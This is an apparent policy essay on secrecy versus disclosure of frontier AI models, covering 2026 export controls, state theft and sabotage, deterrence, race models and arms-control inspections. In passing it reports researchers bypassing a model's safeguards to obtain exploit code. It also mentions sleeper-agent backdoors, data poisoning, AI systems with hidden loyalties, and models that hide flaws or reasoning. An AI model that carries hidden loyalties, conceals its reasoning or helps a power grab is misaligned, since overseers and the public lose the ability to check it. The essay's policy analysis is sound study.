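Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and older versions of Claude. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quoted a senior government official who instead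 blamed the company's response to the problem for damaging trust. Even if Anthropic is right about the flaws, the official may have had reason to be unhappy with its response.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and a large amount of compute for testing.

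Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that the company agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the government could probably also apply such controls to a model that a company never sells. If it did, much of the team at a developer with many foreign researchers could lose access to the model overnight.

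If a company kept a model secret and the government found out later, the government would have all the same powers and much less trust in the company. An executive might still conclude that saying nothing is safer, because this dispute began when outsiders could test Fable 5, and nobody at Amazon could have tested a model that stayed inside Anthropic.

### Telling the president but not Congress

A company that decides to tell its government has reasons to tell only the executive branch. The executive awards contracts, writes export rules and runs the agencies that could protect a model from foreign spies. A president can also share a secret with only a few officials, while a congressional committee includes members of both parties and often works in public.

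The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the government access to a "covered" model, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order told agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking ability and asked the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are covered. Congress has no role in the scheme.

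The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so the period cannot be set for a model that its developer never means to release. A developer may ask for an assessment while a model is still in development. Anthropic's promise of early access has a similar gap, because it concerns testing before broad release.

Congress can issue subpoenas and pass laws, but only if it knows enough to ask the right questions. American intelligence agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of their activities, but a private company's model is not an intelligence activity, at least until an agency starts using it.

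Informing the president alone makes it harder for a company to act against the state, but it creates a danger inside the state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people may refuse. AI systems could replace them. The essay describes three ways in which this could help a small group:

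- The group could give government or military work to AI systems that obey a leader instead of the law.
- It could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then adopt.
- It could have exclusive access to an AI system that is extremely good at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

A hidden model makes the last two easier, because few people outside the small group can examine it or obtain an equivalent. The group could be a company's executives or a president and a few advisers. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that several institutions have access to advanced capabilities, so that each can check the others. Stix and colleagues also warn that power could build up undetected inside a company until it disrupts democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly.

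These arguments describe a possibility without precedent. Armies still depend on people, and a model in a data centre can't physically take over a parliament. The danger grows as armed forces and ministries hand more work to AI. Anthropic's two exceptions concern weapons and surveillance, which would otherwise require many willing people. A company's refusal can therefore restrain its government, but the same company would need restraining if it alone had the most capable system.

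### Theft and sabotage by rival states

A rival that can buy or distil American models stays fairly close behind the public frontier. Suppose that public models trail internal ones by six months and copying takes another four, so the follower is ten months behind. If the leader stops releasing its best models and the follower has no other source of progress, the gap grows to 22 months after a year. A real follower would make discoveries of its own, but it would still have more reason to steal than before.

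IAPS argues that a country that is behind in AI and wants to lead has to steal an internal model as soon as it is trained, because by the time the public can use the model, its developer may have a better one. Theft also saves the cost of training, which IAPS puts at nearly $1 billion for a frontier run in 2025.

AI companies' security was far too weak to stop a determined state. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for AI developers, from one that stops amateurs to one meant to withstand the best-equipped intelligence services. IAPS notes that Google described its safeguards for Gemini 2.5, a leading model of 2025, as in line with the second level. IAPS thinks the fifth level would be too expensive for any company alone, and that developers lack incentives to pay for protections that also benefit their competitors. Governments have more experience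 defending against foreign spies, but they can't help guard a model they don't know about.

A stolen model is worth less to a country with few chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using. China could have run a stolen model, but the United States could have run far more copies. IAPS worries that China's energy supply and willingness to build could reverse this advantage if the stolen model could automate research. The reversal would probably take years unless China also obtained or made many more chips.

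A stolen model also becomes outdated. If the leader's capability doubles every four months, the leader will be eight times as capable as the stolen model after a year, unless the thief improves the model or steals again. A model that can do AI research is therefore the most valuable target, because it can help improve itself.

Someone with access to a model could damage it instead of copying it. IAPS cites 2024 experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests but misbehaved when given a particular trigger. In a 2023 study, as few as 100 corrupted training examples could manipulate a model's output. If a saboteur corrupted a model that a company used to train its successors, the flaw could spread to them. Secrecy makes such a flaw more likely to survive, because fewer outsiders test the model.

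### When a private project looks like a state one

Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo as an extension of state power. The events of 2026 give foreign governments evidence for and against seeing an American company's model the same way. The US government blacklisted Anthropic, which it would not have needed to do if it fully controlled the company. But it also switched off Anthropic's newest models within days, chose which American organisations could have Mythos 5 first, and asked the National Security Agency to help classify future models. Foreign members of Anthropic's partner programme were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

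American officials reason in a similar way about China. When they accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, they added that Beijing probably knew. Either government could therefore mistake a rival country's private company for an arm of the state, and the mistake would be harder to correct if the company had hidden its model. The company's own government could not credibly explain a project it knew nothing about. If it did know, it would have to reveal secrets to show that the project was private.

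### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states might hold one another back by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.

If a state sees a rival getting close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), it has a strong reason to stop the project. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may be in danger if it loses control. The threatened state could begin by spying and then covertly disrupt the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could attack power supplies or bomb data centres. Since each state expects this response, none should expect a bid for dominance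 to succeed.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To make those relations more stable, they suggest that states agree on how sabotage would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and make projects easier to inspect.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, can't work if nobody outside a company knows about its project. No foreign government would know to make a threat, and the home government would not know what to restrain. If a foreign intelligence service finds out, its government may prefer to sabotage the project quietly, since a warning could reveal the source. That might stop one project, but it would not deter the next, because the developer might blame an ordinary fault. MAIM works best when all the governments involved know about the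 project, even if the public does not.

One of the main objections to MAIM is that outsiders can count large buildings but may not be able to see a breakthrough in method, and mistaken suspicion could lead to attacks on innocent projects. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that a state does not need perfect information and that AI companies are vulnerable to spies. The history of technical secrets supports them on detecting that a project exists. Knowing how close the project is to success is much harder, since even Anthropic finds it difficult to measure how much AI speeds up its own research.

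That difficulty also affects when a state should act. Under nuclear deterrence, states respond to an unmistakable event, but AI research may become automated gradually. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest acting when AI systems start to improve AI with no people involved. That threshold is clear in principle, but a company could keep a few people in charge in name only, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

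Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. A missile strike on an American data centre could start a war, so the threat may not be believable. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states can begin with covert measures and leave bombing as a last resort. But covert measures may only delay a project, because the developer will usually have copies of the model and still know how to train it.

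Defenders of MAIM also say that developers can't easily escape it by moving underground, since that would be expensive and take years. This argument is persuasive for the largest training runs, but less persuasive for a smaller run spread over several sites, or for a company doing undeclared work in a publicly known data centre.

When a private company is developing the AI, the state receiving the threat may want to comply but not know what the company is doing. Arms control between governments rarely has this problem. The June export controls suggest that Washington could restrain a company quickly once it knew. MAIM gives governments a reason to monitor their own developers, because a rival might punish them for a project they had not approved.

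### Whether a hidden lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. Secrecy could help a developer gain one, because rivals can't respond to a lead they haven't noticed. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which whoever automates AI research first can use that automation to move further ahead.

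A better model still has to change something outside the data centre. A hidden lead becomes decisive only if

time to turn the lead into power < time until rivals notice + time they need to respond

If new weapons took three years to go from design to large-scale production, and rivals noticed the factories after six months and needed another year to respond, the rivals would be ready 18 months before the weapons were. If AI cut the whole process to one year, the rivals would be six months too late. But faster research shortens only part of the process. If design took one of the three years and AI reduced it to almost nothing, the rest would still take two years, and the rivals would be ready in time.

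Hacking is the main exception because an attack needs no factory. A hidden model could find and use flaws in many systems before anyone knew it existed, so a surprise would be most dangerous here. But disarming a nuclear-armed state would be much harder than disrupting it, because the attacker would have to disable weapons on hidden submarines or isolated networks, with almost no failures and no full rehearsal.

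Rivals may also be closer behind than the leader thinks. Around 1 July 2026, a Chinese model matched a top American model on important cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that led to the export controls, but these were routine tasks and did not show that it could match Mythos 5. Both comparisons involve American models that outsiders knew about, so they are weaker evidence that rivals could catch up with a secret model, which would be harder to copy.

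A company's need for chips and electricity limits it most in a conflict with its own government. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it had before its share offering. The company depends on suppliers to deliver that hardware, utilities to power it and customers to help pay for it. A government that saw a threat could block deliveries of new chips or cut off the power. To overcome that government by surprise, a company would need to achieve most of its aims with the computers it already had, or persuade enough officials to help.

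A company working with its home government would have fewer of these problems. The government could provide land, electricity and armed forces, and could keep its own inspectors away, so a secret shared with it is a more plausible route to dominance than one the company keeps from everyone. But the partners would still need to build so many power stations, chip factories and weapons plants that rival intelligence services would probably notice before most of them were working.

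## Whether secrecy or disclosure is the safer course

People who fear powerful AI have disagreed about secrecy for more than a decade. Some think a careful company should reveal little, because anything it publishes could help a careless one. Others think a hidden system is more dangerous, because very few people can check it or restrain its owners.

### The case for secrecy

Supporters of secrecy argue that disclosure spurs rivals on, spreads dangerous methods and invites theft. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how rivals might react when one company announces a breakthrough. They feel pressure to respond with their own releases, and they often cut their safety tests short.

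The argument for keeping methods secret is stronger. Once an algorithm is published, anyone with enough chips can use it, and nobody can take it back. A company can always publish later, so waiting looks attractive while the danger is uncertain. The argument that disclosure invites theft is weaker, at least for news about what a model can do, because foreign intelligence services already watch the leading developers.

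Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that openness could leave a leading developer too little time for safety work. The developer might need to pause for this work after finishing the rest of its system, for six months in Bostrom's example. If the nearest rival is eight months behind, the leader can pause and still finish first. If the leader had published its methods and the rival had closed the gap to three months, pausing would let the rival, which might be less careful, finish first. The same problem arises if safety measures make an AI system slower or weaker.

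Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. It makes a small group less likely to control the future, and it lets outsiders look for dangers. He suspected that outsiders would help more with safety than with performance, because a developer finds out quickly whether its AI works but can fool itself for a long time about whether it is safe. On balance, he worried most about openness in science and code late in the race. A company could publish freely at first and stop later, but then nobody could treat its early openness as a promise to share the benefits.

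A lead gives a company time for safety work only if the company chooses to use it that way. The company also has to know roughly how far ahead it is, which is difficult if its rivals are secretive too.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models how much risk competing teams would take to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise succeeds.

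Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. Losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and the teams don't care who wins when e is 0.

Suppose first that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It would then get just under s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore stay in front only if

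s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay ahead. If enmity falls to 0.5, it accepts a 40% chance.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x ÷ (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, but they rarely win. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose µ ÷ (en), again up to 1. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

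| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information can make a race more dangerous, because teams in their model are always safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. In 2013 they could reasonably say that real teams were close to that state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A company with a hidden frontier model now knows a good deal about its own capability, so its realistic choice is whether to share that knowledge. Sharing raises the risk of disaster from 33% to 42% in one case of the model, but lowers it from 78% to 67% in another. Enmity between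 teams and the number of teams often affect the risk more than whether they share what they know.

The model leaves out much of the dispute. In the model, disclosure reveals how capable a team is but never helps another team copy it, outsiders can't make anyone's AI safer, and each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking.

Another assumption is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed it by adding luck. In their version, a team whose score is higher by d wins with probability

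1 ÷ (1 + exp(−md))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. Learning about a rival can then have opposite effects. Two teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while two that discover they are close cut corners to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that sharing the information is safer than keeping it private unless the race is very decisive.

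Secrecy made the race for the atomic bomb worse. American leaders did not know how close Germany was to building one. Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. Nobody knows how decisive a race to superintelligence would be, so models of such races can't show whether AI companies should reveal their capabilities. The models do undermine the general claim that rivals are safer when they know less about each other.

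### The case for disclosure

In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that building AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the newest system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. They might, for example, have to judge whether a well-behaved system was only pretending, or choose whether to spend months on a redesign that would make the system easier to monitor but less powerful.

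Kokotajlo compares these choices with a debate inside the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. He expects an AGI project to have equally serious arguments, but with more speculation and fewer calculations than the physicists had.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman system with goals or flaws its makers did not intend, run by people who think it is safe. Many flaws would be harmless because staff would notice and fix them. But some could lead the system to hide them, and a single such flaw could be catastrophic once the system had wide access and responsibility. Kokotajlo offers no data for this forecast, but the reports of unreleased models that hide their reasoning make it more plausible than it was when he published it in April 2025.

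Even if the system did what its owners wanted, they would have enormous power over everyone else. Kokotajlo worries about a deliberate takeover of the US government, but also about more ordinary temptations. Leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear being tried if they gave up power, and might ask their AI systems how to avoid a trial. This could happen even if the leaders had no bad intentions at the start.

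He also thinks China, the country secrecy was supposed to stop, would find out about an AGI project just as the Soviet Union found out about the atomic bomb. China would then learn little from published test results and safety arguments that was new or would help it catch up. He may be too confident about this, because a spy who discovers that a project exists may still not know how well it is going.

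Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he thought openness would cause an intense race, which a team willing to cut corners or seize power would win. He now thinks the race is happening anyway and that only international coordination could slow it much. He had also thought of openness as a choice between publishing everything and hiding everything, and had underrated the danger of concentrated power. He once believed the best protection was for good people to get AGI first, but now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse their power.

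He proposes only limited disclosure. Once its models reached an agreed score, a company would publish its best internal results on every important measure. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models its staff were using. It would also publish its reasons for thinking the models were safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public without prior approval. He is less sure of these proposals than of the general argument.

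Giving more researchers access to a model could make its flaws more likely to be found. If each researcher has a 0.1% chance of noticing a certain flaw, 30 have a 3% chance of finding it between them, while 10,000 are almost certain to. This assumes that they work independently and can see the flaw. If it shows up only in the training records, 10,000 people who can only question the model will all miss it. A company would also have to watch so many accounts carefully, since someone could use any of them to distil the model.

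### Whether rivals already race as hard as they can

Kokotajlo is largely right about spending, since the leading companies' compute budgets are already growing very fast. But a rival can also respond by taking fewer safety precautions, and the leading companies still have precautions they could drop. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of safety concerns, which neither would have done if it were racing as hard as it could.

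Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival. Pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player a step and a half and paid more. But unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

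The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns in the 338 players' choices. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice rose by roughly 80% to 90% if an opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

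This is only modest evidence about AI companies. The players were competing in a simple game, the researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and no group played in secret. Still, the players clearly adjusted their speed to their opponents' behavior, and their opponents' recklessness had a clearer effect than their opponents' lead. If companies behave similarly, a leader that discloses only its model's capabilities could alarm its rivals, while one that also proves it is being careful could calm them.

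*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks publicly. A company that thinks its rivals are catching up may therefore cut back on safety and disclosure when outsiders most need to know what it is doing.

### What to disclose, and to whom

In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Bostrom also judged each kind of openness separately. The last column of this table gives a reasonable audience for each kind of information about a dangerous frontier model.

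| What a company could disclose | What outsiders gain | Main danger | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | They can run, study and change the model | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies | Only people working under the developer's security |
| Training methods | They can check and repeat the research | Rivals catch up, including careless ones | Auditors, where they need it to check a claim |
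| Capabilities | They can prepare defences, laws and plans | Rivals may take more risks | Government and defenders at once, the public soon after |
| Safety evidence | They can find mistakes and reuse good safety techniques | Some details show how to get round safeguards | The public, without those details |
| Internal uses | They can see whether AI is building its successor or gaining influence | Rivals learn the company's plans | Government and auditors in detail, the public in outline |

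Much of the dispute disappears when disclosing each kind of information is treated as a separate question. Kokotajlo does not want terrorists to have the weights. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good if it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. Someone could accept every argument for keeping a training method secret and still think the public should know the model exists.

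Commentators differ most over whether to disclose capabilities. Bostrom thought disclosure would help society prepare but might intensify the race, and would make nationalisation more likely because a government would know when to step in. Peter Wildeford argues in Transformer's article that the public should hear about a capability soon after the company notices it. IAPS, which he co-founded, suggests using the time before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers can use it. These two ideas are compatible if the company tells defenders first and sets a date for telling everyone else.

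Information about a model's safety can overlap with information about its capabilities and training. A convincing argument that a model is safe usually has to describe what the model can do, and evidence about a new safeguard may reveal something about how the company trained the model. Companies could use this overlap as an excuse to publish nothing. An outside reviewer who has seen the full document can judge whether the company's redactions are justified.

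### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines a similar problem between states. An inspection must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information to attack. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states can't make a deal that depends on inspections, even though both would save money by not arming.

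Suppose a secret weapons project has a 20% chance of success in each period and costs 2 to run. Success would leave the cheating state 60 better off than being caught. Keeping the deal is worth 20, which the state loses if its project either succeeds or is discovered. If inspectors have a chance τ of discovering a project that has not yet succeeded, then cheating does not pay when

20 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) ≥ 0.2 × 60 − 2

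So inspectors would need to find at least 37.5% of projects. If faster research raised the chance of success to 30%, they would need to find at least 71%. If any inspection able to find more than half of the projects also exposed the state to attack, the two sides could make a deal at the slower pace but not at the faster one. Faster AI research could make agreements harder to reach in the same way.

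Iraq in the 1990s shows how a refusal to admit inspectors can be misread and end in war. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden his weapons programmes, but that office also ran his personal security. The CIA had reportedly placed people in earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections to protect him, while American officials took its refusal as proof that it still had weapons. A company that keeps inspectors away from its servers may likewise be protecting its training methods rather than hiding a model.

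States have sometimes found ways to check compliance with arms limits without exposing too many military secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not armies or air forces. In the 1980s the United States first proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The treaty the two countries eventually signed used narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

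AI is much more like aircraft than battleships, because civilian and military versions look alike and developers can change them quickly. AI is also developed and used alongside many other secrets, so Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from military sites, where inspectors would see more that is unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues want checks that confirm compliance without exposing trade or state secrets, but they list problems that researchers still have to solve. Politics can matter as much as technology. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can create openings for agreements, including some with intensive inspections.

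### Confidential reports, auditors and milestones

Confidential reporting to government, which some laws already require, gives officials time to prepare without directly informing rivals. IAPS proposes going further by testing internal models earlier in development and giving companies more government help against spies. This approach deals well with foreign theft but much less well with concentrated power, since the officials who read the reports could belong to the small group Kokotajlo fears. Sending the reports to several institutions, including some outside the president's control, would reduce that danger but make leaks more likely.

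An outside auditor can answer a narrow question, such as whether a company has any model much better than the ones it has disclosed, and keep everything else confidential. Coe and Vaynman note that such a third party could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security. But both sides must trust it to report violations and to keep spies out, and the inspections in Iraq did not meet that condition. An AI company can choose an auditor more easily than two hostile states can, though an auditor it chooses and pays may be reluctant to embarrass it.

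Publishing milestones, such as Kokotajlo's agreed score, would also warn the public. If every company accepted the same rule in advance, publishing a result would look less like a boast or a threat. The rule would also stop a company from announcing only its most flattering results. But a company could postpone the test that triggers disclosure, and a benchmark that works today may be useless a year later. A regulator could reduce both problems by setting testing dates and replacing old benchmarks. One commenter on Transformer's article asked whether compulsory disclosure might lead companies to hide their models. Companies are more likely to do this if they think nobody will find them.

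A leader could also trade information for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are large, the gap between the two countries determines whether they can avoid a race. A leader that stays fully hidden can't offer such a deal, because its rival doesn't know there is anything to gain.

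### Sharing ownership instead of information

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in the companies developing AGI. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could own perhaps up to 20% each. Some shares would carry more votes than others. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, but it would still regulate safety and could stop development. Bostrom hopes that rivals who would profit from the company's success would be less desperate to beat or sabotage it.

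In the race model, exchanging shares lowers enmity (e). Suppose two teams each own 20% of the other and care only about money. A rival's success is worth a quarter as much to a team as its own, so e falls from 1 to 0.75. With two teams, µ at 2 and everyone's capabilities known, the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 33%. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance falls from 33% to about 26%. In this example, exchanging shares reduces the risk by about as much as keeping capabilities private does.

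But governments care about more than money. A country with 20% of the shares could still fear that the United States would deny it the best models or use them against it. Bostrom accepts that this fear would keep rivals working on their own projects, and he expects shared ownership to reduce their urgency only slightly under present conditions. He still argues that shared ownership is better than a nationalised American project, which would leave out about 96% of the world's people.

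Ownership also gives shareholders less control than it seems to. Wealthy people and large funds would hold most of the shares, and founders could keep most of the votes, as Anthropic's have. Shareholders can't vote sensibly on how to use a model they don't know exists. Listing on a stock market would force a company to disclose more, which Bostrom says is one reason AI companies have stayed private. He suggests that a company could minimize disclosure by listing somewhere like Bermuda or the Cayman Islands. People all over the world could then own shares in a company without knowing that it had a powerful AI system.
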